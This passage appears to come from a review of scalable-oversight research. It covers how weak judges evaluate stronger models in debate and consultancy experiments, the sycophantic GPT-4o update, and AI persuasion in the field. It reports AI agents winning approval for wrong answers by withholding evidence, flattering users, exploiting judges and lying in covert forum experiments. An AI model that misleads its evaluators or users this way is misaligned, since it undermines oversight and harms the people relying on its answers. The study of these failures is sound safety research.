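If each contest is over a wrong answer, the agent's win rate is the evaluator's false acceptance rate. The first 200 rating points of advantage raise it from 50 to 76 per cent, the next 200 raise it to 91 per cent, and the 400 after that add only 8 percentage points. So the payoff from persuasion levels off even if the agent's persuasive skill grows steadily.

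These ratings measure skill at one particular contest, which need not keep pace with general capability. Engels and colleagues assume that the two are related by a curve with three parts. If $g$ is a model's general capability, its rating at the contest is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

When a model's general capability is below $g_1$, it is too weak to play sensibly, so small improvements don't help. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its rating rises by $m$ points for each point of capability. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as the game allows, as two good players do at noughts and crosses.

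Persuasion and detection have separate curves, with slopes $m_P$ and $m_D$. On the rising stretch of both, an evaluator with general capability $e$ facing an agent that is $\Delta$ points more capable is behind in the contest by

$$G = c + m_P\,\Delta + (m_P - m_D)\,e$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on which side the game favours. If the evaluator stays the same and only the agent improves, $G$ grows at the rate $m_P$, and the slope for detection is irrelevant. If both improve and the general gap stays the same, the result depends on which slope is steeper.

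The table shows three invented cases in which the agent is always 400 points more capable than the evaluator and $c$ is zero.

| Persuasion slope | Detection slope | Evaluator wins at first | Evaluator wins after both gain 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 3% |

The same gap in general capability can therefore leave the evaluator with anywhere from a 3 to a 50 per cent chance of success, so the size of that gap is not enough to predict how often the agent can mislead its evaluator.

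### Mafia and Debate

Engels and colleagues estimated these slopes by having language models play games against one another, including Mafia, in which one player is secretly a killer and the other five are villagers. The killer eliminates a player each night. Each day the survivors discuss who the killer might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. More capable models played both roles better, but the villagers' rating rose faster with capability than the killer's, so detection improved faster than deception.

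This is encouraging for an evaluator that improves along with its agent, but less so for one that stays the same, because the killer's rating also rose, and a better killer would still beat the same villagers more often. The researchers also tested only games with five villagers, who could share information with each other.

In the Debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge chose the winner. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general capability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Two other question sets gave similar results, and both ratings were mostly flat on a fourth. Each set had only 20 questions.

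The rating could be flat even if more capable models are better at arguing for wrong answers. Each result pairs one judge with one debating model, so the same model evidently argued both sides. A more capable debater then makes a better case for the wrong answer but also faces a better case for the right one, whereas an agent that argues alone before its evaluator has no opponent.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of evaluators would do. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total general gap of 400 points, they put the chance of success at 13.5 per cent in Mafia and 51.7 per cent in Debate. The Debate figure is close to the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing. Both estimates go beyond the data, since the weakest and strongest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart.

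Each model's Chatbot Arena rating served as the measure of its general capability. Those ratings come from visitors' votes, so they may partly reflect how persuasive a model is. If so, the horizontal axis of the curves already includes some of what the vertical axis is supposed to measure.

The researchers also gave the models roles, as deceiver or detector, and a model may try harder, or less hard, when its own reward is at stake. No model trained against the evaluator it faced, so the ratings don't reflect what an agent would learn from the evaluator's verdicts. Such learning can have a large effect. In 150 steps of training, Wang's smaller agent raised its approval rate with the 3-billion-parameter judge from 57 to 91 per cent, with no change in the size of either model.

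## Weaker judges hearing one advocate or two

An evaluator who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone else points it out. Researchers test this by giving a judge a question with two possible answers and letting more capable models argue about them. In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for a single answer while the judge asks it questions. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner.

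Consultancy resembles ordinary feedback training because the agent tries only to win approval, and nobody else has both the knowledge and the motive to contradict it. Experimenters usually give the consultant the right answer to defend half the time and the wrong answer the other half. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this even split as simulating a worst case of feedback training, in which the feedback doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

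Debate adds an opponent that wins only if the judge rejects the agent's answer. This rewards the opponent for exposing real errors but also for making a correct answer look wrong, so debate helps only if real errors are easier to demonstrate than invented ones.

### One question in both formats

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about old science-fiction stories they could not read. The advocates had the full text, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and a tool marked each quotation they used as genuine if it matched the story exactly.

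One question was why nobody in a small town knows who Haron Gorka is. The right answer was that he is a visitor from another star, and the wrong one was that he is using a false name. A consultant defending the wrong answer quoted a post office worker who had never heard of Gorka, and added that the police hadn't either. The human judge asked whether Gorka might be an alien with an alias, and later whether he might be a recluse using his real name, but the consultant dismissed both ideas. The judge chose the false name with 55 per cent confidence, remarking that there seemed to be no evidence of an alien.

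The story did contain such evidence. A character says, "We've been tripping for centuries, visiting every habitable star system", but the consultant left this out. The judge couldn't tell whether the evidence didn't exist or the consultant was withholding it.

In a debate on the same question, the opponent could read the story too and would have good reason to quote that line. The judge would know the quotation was genuine, and the advocate for the false name would have to explain it away.

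An opponent doesn't always find the right line, though. In another debate, the question was what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator tell each other their jobs. One is researching sources of meat, and the other is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Each debater quoted a different job and attributed it to Paul. The debater with the right answer repeated the same quotation in all three rounds but never quoted the lines that would have shown who was speaking, and the judge guessed wrong.

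These two cases are typical. Khan and colleagues examined the 161 wrong verdicts that people gave in their main test. In 74 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant. In 67 per cent of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Debate therefore shifts the work of finding decisive evidence from the judge to the opposing debater, who is better placed to do it.

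### Accuracy with one advocate and with two

In the main test, copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. The consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument.

| Judge | Accuracy unaided | With a consultant | With two debaters |
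|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Since the consultant is right half the time, these accuracies can be converted into the evaluator's discrimination:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{T - F}{2}$$

In consultancy, discrimination was 0.56 with human judges and 0.08 with the model judge. A score of 0.08 means that if the model judge approved 90 per cent of right answers, it would also have approved 82 per cent of wrong ones. In debate, the advocate for the wrong answer won 24 per cent of the time with the model judge and 12 per cent with human judges.

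People's confidence after a debate was also a useful guide to whether they were right. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 per cent. The model judge was overconfident and tended to prefer longer arguments and give some credit to quotations marked as unverified.

### Stronger consultants and stronger debaters

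Khan and colleagues then kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and varied the strength of the advocates by using different models, choosing from more or fewer candidate arguments, and sometimes having a model criticise an argument so that the advocate could revise it. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did.

Consultants improved most at arguing for wrong answers. Suppose a judge approves 85 per cent of a consultant's right answers and 55 per cent of its wrong ones, so the judge is 65 per cent accurate. A more persuasive consultant might raise these rates to 92 and 76 per cent. Its overall approval then rises from 70 to 84 per cent, with three quarters of the gain coming from wrong answers. The judge's accuracy falls to 58 per cent. If the judge approved everything, accuracy would be 50 per cent and the consultant could gain no more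 approval.

Khan and colleagues suggest that feedback training had already taught the models to argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so choosing the best of many attempts helped mainly with the wrong ones. Judges may also have already approved most right answers, leaving much room for improvement only on the wrong ones.

When two copies of the same model debate, one wins whenever the other loses, so the model's average approval stays at 50 per cent however persuasive it becomes. Extra skill can change only which side wins, and in this experiment it helped the side with the right answer more. The experimenters gave Elo ratings to 20 debaters in a tournament and found that those with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer. On a separate set of questions, the judge was also more accurate when copies of these stronger debaters faced each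 other.

The stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and invented fewer, which may be how they helped the judge. When the experimenters removed the quotation tool, accuracy fell in both formats because an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a story. The gain from stronger debaters may therefore depend on evidence the judge can verify.

Some other features of the experiment probably made debate look better. Models trained to be honest sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's task easier. The same model judged the debates and selected the most persuasive arguments, and accuracy improved less when a different model selected them. The capability gap was also narrow. Every advocate had information that the judge lacked, but none was more capable than GPT-4-Turbo.

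A smaller test with people had similar results. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were less persuasive consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and people were also less accurate when these weaker models debated. This test used different questions from the main one, so question difficulty may explain some of the difference.

### When the judge can see everything

The hidden stories gave the advocates an advantage in information but not in skill. Khan and colleagues also tested debate with a gap in skill alone, using GPT-4 as the debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as the judge on general-knowledge questions. The judge was no more accurate after hearing the debate than when it answered alone.

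Kenton and colleagues examined the difference systematically, using nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the advocates could read. In the others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the advocates. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advocates, and four models of different strength served as judges.

When the experimenters assigned each advocate an answer to defend, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time can easily make a judge less accurate than if it had heard nothing. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Judges did better still on these questions when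 they could read the article.

When the judge could see everything, the results depended on the judge's strength. Debate made Gemma 7B less accurate than it was alone, helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, also did worse after hearing them than alone.

More persuasive debaters also helped the judge less than in the earlier study. They made the judge modestly more accurate on questions with hidden articles, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend on the other questions. Choosing the best of four arguments made a debater more likely to win but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. These comparisons used only opening arguments, and the main judge was at least as strong as every debater, so they don't show what happens when debaters keep improving past the judge's level.

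### Agents that choose their own answers

An agent in ordinary feedback training chooses its own answer and is usually right more than half the time. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues looked only at conversations where the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have chosen itself. In these, the consultant was right on 88 per cent of the questions with hidden articles and 84 per cent of the text questions without them.

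Judges were about as convinced by this consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so $T$ and $F$ were nearly equal, and the consultant would have gained almost no approval by correcting its mistakes. In the matching version of debate, one debater defended the answer it believed and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected many more of the first debater's wrong answers than they had of the consultant's, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

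Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 88 right. A judge who hears only the agent approves 90 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. When the judge also hears an opponent, it approves 80 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Agent alone | Agent with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 79.2 | 70.4 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10.8 | 6.0 |
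| Correct verdicts by the judge | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| Discrimination ($T - F$) | 0 | 0.3 |

In this invented example, the judge gives fewer correct verdicts in debate, but debate gives a much better training reward. The judge who hears a lone agent gets most verdicts right only because the agent is usually right. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern on questions about articles the judges couldn't see. Judges who heard a lone consultant were more accurate overall than judges of debates, but much worse at noticing when the consultant was wrong.

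Assigning the answers also tends to understate how convincing an agent's own mistakes are. When an experimenter tells a model to defend a wrong answer, both the model and the judge may easily see the error. Judges were less accurate about wrong answers the consultant had chosen than about wrong answers it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a capable model gets wrong by itself are harder than average.

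### A critic and a stronger judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, moved closer to realistic conditions. In debate, the agent wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then decided whether to agree with it. In consultancy, the agent wrote and defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole task. The experimenters scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

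Debate improved the score in three of five pairings of agent and judge. The gains were 0.140 for a pair of Qwen models on programming, and 0.140 and 0.157 for Gemini and Claude models on the puzzles. In these pairings, judges who also heard a critic accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers roughly as often as before.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. In one of these pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 82 per cent of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31 per cent of its correct debate verdicts. In debate, it began to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it.

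One of the successful pairings shows how the benefit depends on the gap. The agent and critic were both Qwen3.5-122B, and the original judge was the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. Elasky and colleagues then gave the same arguments to a judge as large as the debaters. They also tried each judge with simpler instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
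| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

Debate's lead over consultancy was 0.033 with the stronger judge and 0.140 with the weaker one. The lead grew because weakening the judge lowered its score a lot in consultancy, where the agent argued alone, but hardly at all in debate, where a critic was present.

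But the size of this effect depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to treat the agent's defence as biased and to trace an example for itself. With those instructions, replacing the larger judge with the smaller one lowered the consultancy score by 0.113, compared with 0.046 with the simpler version. The smaller judge seems to have responded to the original instructions by rejecting correct solutions, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes in its own counterexamples.

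The critic's first message provided essentially all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution, did not bring the same benefit. It made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy in one pairing and lowered it in another.

These results are more encouraging about lone agents than those of Kenton and colleagues, whose judges could hardly tell a consultant's right choices from its wrong ones. The newer judges were much stronger, and many worked through the task before giving a verdict. Kenton's team had told its judges to answer immediately, although letting them reason first had, if anything, made them worse. Programs may also be easier to check than answers to general questions.

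### Human and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of people and models. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, a participant might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken view. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, either alone or against a copy of itself.

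In the debate group, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. These changes exaggerate the difference between the formats, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only 9 points. With fewer than 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, and 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Other people read debates and then discussed them in groups. Their accuracy had already reached 63 per cent before the discussion, which makes a real benefit more likely.

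Results for model judges varied widely. The table gives their accuracy before and after debate when the researchers had not told them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change distinguishable from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
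| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent with a single consultant, and did about as badly with two opposing advocates, so adding an opponent did not protect this judge.

The basic difference between people and models that the study's title suggests may partly reflect their different starting positions. The models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so an argument for the false statement could lower their accuracy more than an argument for the true one could raise it. The researchers tried to remove this advantage by instructing some models to hold mistaken beliefs, but a model that then kept its mistaken belief may only have been following its instructions. In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, where neither people nor models could know the answer in advance, debate helped both, although people remained more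 accurate.

Claude Sonnet 4's response to these instructions also differed between formats. When it began with a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent, while consultancy raised it from 11 to 21 per cent. When it began with a true belief, debate raised its accuracy slightly, while consultancy lowered it from 92 to 75 per cent. A lone consultant seems to have been able to move the judge in either direction, whereas a judge that heard both sides could pick the argument that agreed with its existing belief.

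### Advisers who can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that a weak judge should not have to decide between two sophisticated arguments. In their method, two models that disagree look for the specific claim that their disagreement depends on. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the discussion and gives a verdict.

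The study used 620 difficult questions, mostly from graduate-level science and other expert subjects. Two capable models had disagreed on each question, and exactly one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
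| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would score 50 per cent. Judges who heard a debate did no better than that on average, although they did well in some conditions and badly in others. Debate's apparent gain over the unaided judge could come entirely from narrowing many possible answers to two.

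In a comparison using one pair of advisers and judges of different strengths, the new method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict between two arguments, while a weaker one does better by checking an agreed conclusion.

The judge did very little checking. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore came almost entirely from the advisers, and the judge accepted nearly every mistake they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest and try to find the truth. If training rewarded both advisers for the judge's approval, the easiest way to get it would be to agree with each other, whether or not the answer was right. The experiment also didn't test a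 single adviser, so it can't show how much either format improves on an agent arguing alone.

### How far an opponent reduces the payoff

The results are most consistent when the agent has hidden information that an opponent can reveal. A lone consultant can win approval for a wrong answer by leaving things out, but an opponent with the same document can supply what is missing. This fits economic models in which competing senders cannot forge evidence. It is less informative about agents whose advantage is skill, because a judge may hear a valid objection and still not understand it.

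An opponent seems to help most when the skill gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Carro and colleagues tentatively propose this to explain why debate failed both with judges close to the debaters in ability and with very small models. The pattern fits much of the evidence from Kenton and colleagues. A judge as capable as the debaters can often find an error without help, while a very weak judge can't tell which debater has found one. People fit the pattern less well, since they presumably faced the largest gap in the 2026 experiment but gained more from debate than most of the models did.

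If the capability gap became so wide that a judge picked between debaters at random, the agent would win half the time whether it was right or wrong. A credulous judge who approved everything would accept more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Neither judge would be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so the random judge's lower false acceptance rate would not give the agent any more incentive to be honest.

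The benefit also depends on the opponent keeping up with the agent. An agent defending a wrong answer against an opponent rated 100 Elo points higher should win 36 per cent of the time. If both gain 200 points, its chance stays at 36 per cent, or falls if greater skill favours the right answer, as Khan and colleagues found. If only the agent gains 200 points, its chance rises to 64 per cent. Most of the experiments use two copies of one model, so they show what happens when an agent and its opponent improve together.

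Training advocates on the judge's verdicts could teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but none of these experiments did this. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training debaters against a weaker judge made them more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that training through debate led to less reward hacking than training a lone agent.

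## Approval and persuasion in deployed systems

Chatbot companies collect far more verdicts from ordinary users than any experimenter collects from paid judges. They use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to compare versions of a model, and sometimes to train the next one. Nobody records whether the reply behind a click was correct, so no one can calculate a false acceptance rate from the ratings. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts showing that users sometimes approved of replies that were bad for them.

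### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

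OpenAI traces the problem mainly to its reward signals. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the frank answer earns more as long as

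$$0.8(1 - w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 - w) + 0.9w$$

which is true when $w$ is below one third. A change that gives clicks a fifth of the weight leaves the frank answer ahead. A second change of the same size would also be harmless alone, but the two together bring the share to two fifths, and training then favours flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI first tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. The company's automated test results looked good too, although none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive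 signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval favoured the flattering model in both training and testing. A trial that measures what users like is unlikely to catch a fault that comes from training on those same preferences. The expert testers did somewhat better, but they complained about tone and style, and none of them mentioned sycophancy.

The episode is weaker evidence of the size of the persuasion payoff. OpenAI's account gives no figure for the rise in approval. It describes the diagnosis as an early assessment and includes no test that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. Much of what users approved of was also validation rather than claims that could be wrong. And OpenAI was retraining an existing model, so approval diverged from users' interests without any obvious widening of the capability gap.

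OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This approach resembles the delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues used in their simulated shop, and it works only if users eventually find out whether the advice was good.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

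In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might leave users less able to run their own lives, a risk they call disempowerment potential. They looked for three kinds of this risk: that a user would come to believe something false, hand moral judgements over to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. In a severe case of the first kind, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. In a severe case of the third, a user might constantly ask Claude what to do or say in many areas of life.

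Language models sorted the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. Of 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025, Opus classified 0.076 per cent as having a severe risk of false belief. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

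To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This held for all three kinds of risk and across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, but those who had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending an ex-partner a message it had written, gave one much less often.

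The contrast fits the idea that people approve of bad help until they see the consequences, but the researchers' method of identifying these cases produces some of it automatically. They recognised harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and a user who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They recognised false beliefs partly by remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with a good rating. This objection applies less to the finding about potential, at least for false beliefs, because the scale there mostly describes what Claude did.

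The high ratings could also have innocent explanations. A user who asks for a ready-made break-up message and gets a good one may rate it highly because it is what they wanted. People who rely heavily on Claude may rate it generously whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative replies to the same users, so they can't say whether the disempowering replies caused the extra approval.

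The conversations contained little of the skilled argument seen in the persuasion experiments. Where users risked believing something false, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, the user proposed a belief, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. An agent needs hardly any advantage in knowledge or skill to agree with someone, so approval earned this way may depend much less on the capability gap than approval earned with a convincing but wrong proof.

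Users appeared to prefer disempowering replies, but selecting replies with Anthropic's own reward model made them neither much more nor much less common. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets. The share of selected replies that were disempowering barely changed as the sets grew. The reward model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't give disempowering replies higher scores. Because it didn't consistently give them lower scores either, training on it would probably have little effect on how often a model produces them.

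This result and the GPT-4o episode suggest that the danger comes from using raw clicks as a reward. Simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues supported the same conclusion, since a model in them learned to exploit susceptible users. Real clicks now show a similar incentive, although nobody outside the companies can see how much weight they give clicks in training.

### A rising trend with several possible causes

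The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues decline to conclude from this that more capable models disempower people more.

The rise took several months, whereas a new model would probably cause a jump on its release. Users also revealed more distress and vulnerability over the year. They may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Conversations moved towards personal subjects, which carry more risk, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change of topic can't fully explain the rise.

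A better model could increase the share of rated conversations that are disempowering without making any conversation worse, a possibility Sharma and colleagues raise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 400 are complaints about basic failures and 30 (3 per cent) are disempowering. If a new model fixes most of the failures and 300 of the complaints disappear, the same 30 conversations make up 4.3 per cent of the remaining 700.

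To isolate the effect of the capability gap, a company would have to randomly assign users to weaker and stronger models trained on the same reward, then check later which of the answers users approved had helped them. Neither company's account describes such a test, and in both cases the training, the users and the product changed together.

### Laboratory persuasion and real campaigns

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. This has happened in one narrow setting. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models now beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. In the autumn of 2026, several writers asked why so little of this ability was visible elsewhere.

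Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Chatbot conversations cost very little to run, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably spent on getting people to take part.

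Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds almost no effect of AI persuasion on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 per cent of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas effective Republican persuasion should have made the polls underestimate the Republicans. Some campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. In one of these campaigns, 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

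The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversational persuasion. An AI-generated advertisement is a one-way message that happens to be cheap to make, and an election result has too many causes for the spending on one kind of advertisement to stand out. The canvassing figures are more useful because they separate reach from persuasiveness. The average effect on everyone a campaign targets is

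$$\text{average effect} = \text{share who listen} \times \text{effect on those who listen}$$

In experiments, the best models achieve shifts of about 12 points on a 100-point scale. If a conversation moved every voter who replied by that much, but only 1.7 per cent replied, the average shift among all voters contacted would be 0.2 points, which no poll could detect. Models could therefore be as persuasive as the experiments suggest without having a visible effect.

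Tadepalli's other evidence comes from covert influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The findings fit the same explanation, since an argument can't persuade people who never read it. However, the report dates from 2024, so it is limited evidence about current models.

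In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and influencing whole populations. This leads to a lower estimate of AI's ability, with current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Linch bases this more on an overall impression of their real-world effects than on the experiments. Linch also notes that the charity donations in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues were fractions of a pound, so the results may not predict how people give larger sums.

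One of Linch's examples points in the opposite direction. OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The ratings placed the model at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum and reported that they did better than 98 per cent of its users. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures the quality of arguments and the second measures changed minds. The accounts also lied freely, for instance by posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Still, persuasion seems to have worked at least as well outside the laboratory as the laboratory test implied, although posters on that forum had already agreed to listen.

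Whether Altman's forecast looks right therefore depends on whether persuasion includes winning an audience. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) gives a reason to expect AI to become more persuasive even without manipulation. The easiest way to persuade people, he argues, is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader and then show them true evidence for it. A sufficiently intelligent model could be superhumanly good at finding such opportunities, so honest persuasion alone could make AI highly persuasive. An agent that won approval this way would mostly be getting correct answers accepted, so its persuasion payoff need not grow.

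### An evaluator who has to listen

The difficulty of getting people's attention, which Simon and Tadepalli describe, hardly protects an evaluator. A campaign's chatbot may get a reply from one voter in sixty, but a paid rater reads every answer, as does an automated evaluator, which isn't subject to boredom.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly and trust the AI by default. Most of these conditions also hold in evaluation. A rater who sees an unfamiliar physics problem has no long-held opinion about the answer, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people trusted the models from the first conversation. A rater in ordinary feedback training also usually hears no opposing advocate, unlike a voter in an election. Laboratory experiments are therefore probably a better guide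 than the midterm elections to how an agent might influence its evaluator.

Ordinary users of a chatbot are in a similar position, since they start the conversation and want an answer. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday requests for information and advice and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from five language models. By the same classification, 63 per cent of popular human replies on Reddit contained one. The most common technique was a logical appeal, which honest explanations also use, so the figure for models is less alarming than it sounds. The study had no real users and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, but it suggests that chatbot users are given arguments in almost every reply, whether or not anyone intended to persuade them.

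Evaluators have some defences that voters and casual users lack. A company can train them, pay them for correct verdicts, and give them time and tools to check an answer. It can also tell them that the agent gains from their approval. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o when the users in its trial did not, though this made no difference until the company was willing to act on it.

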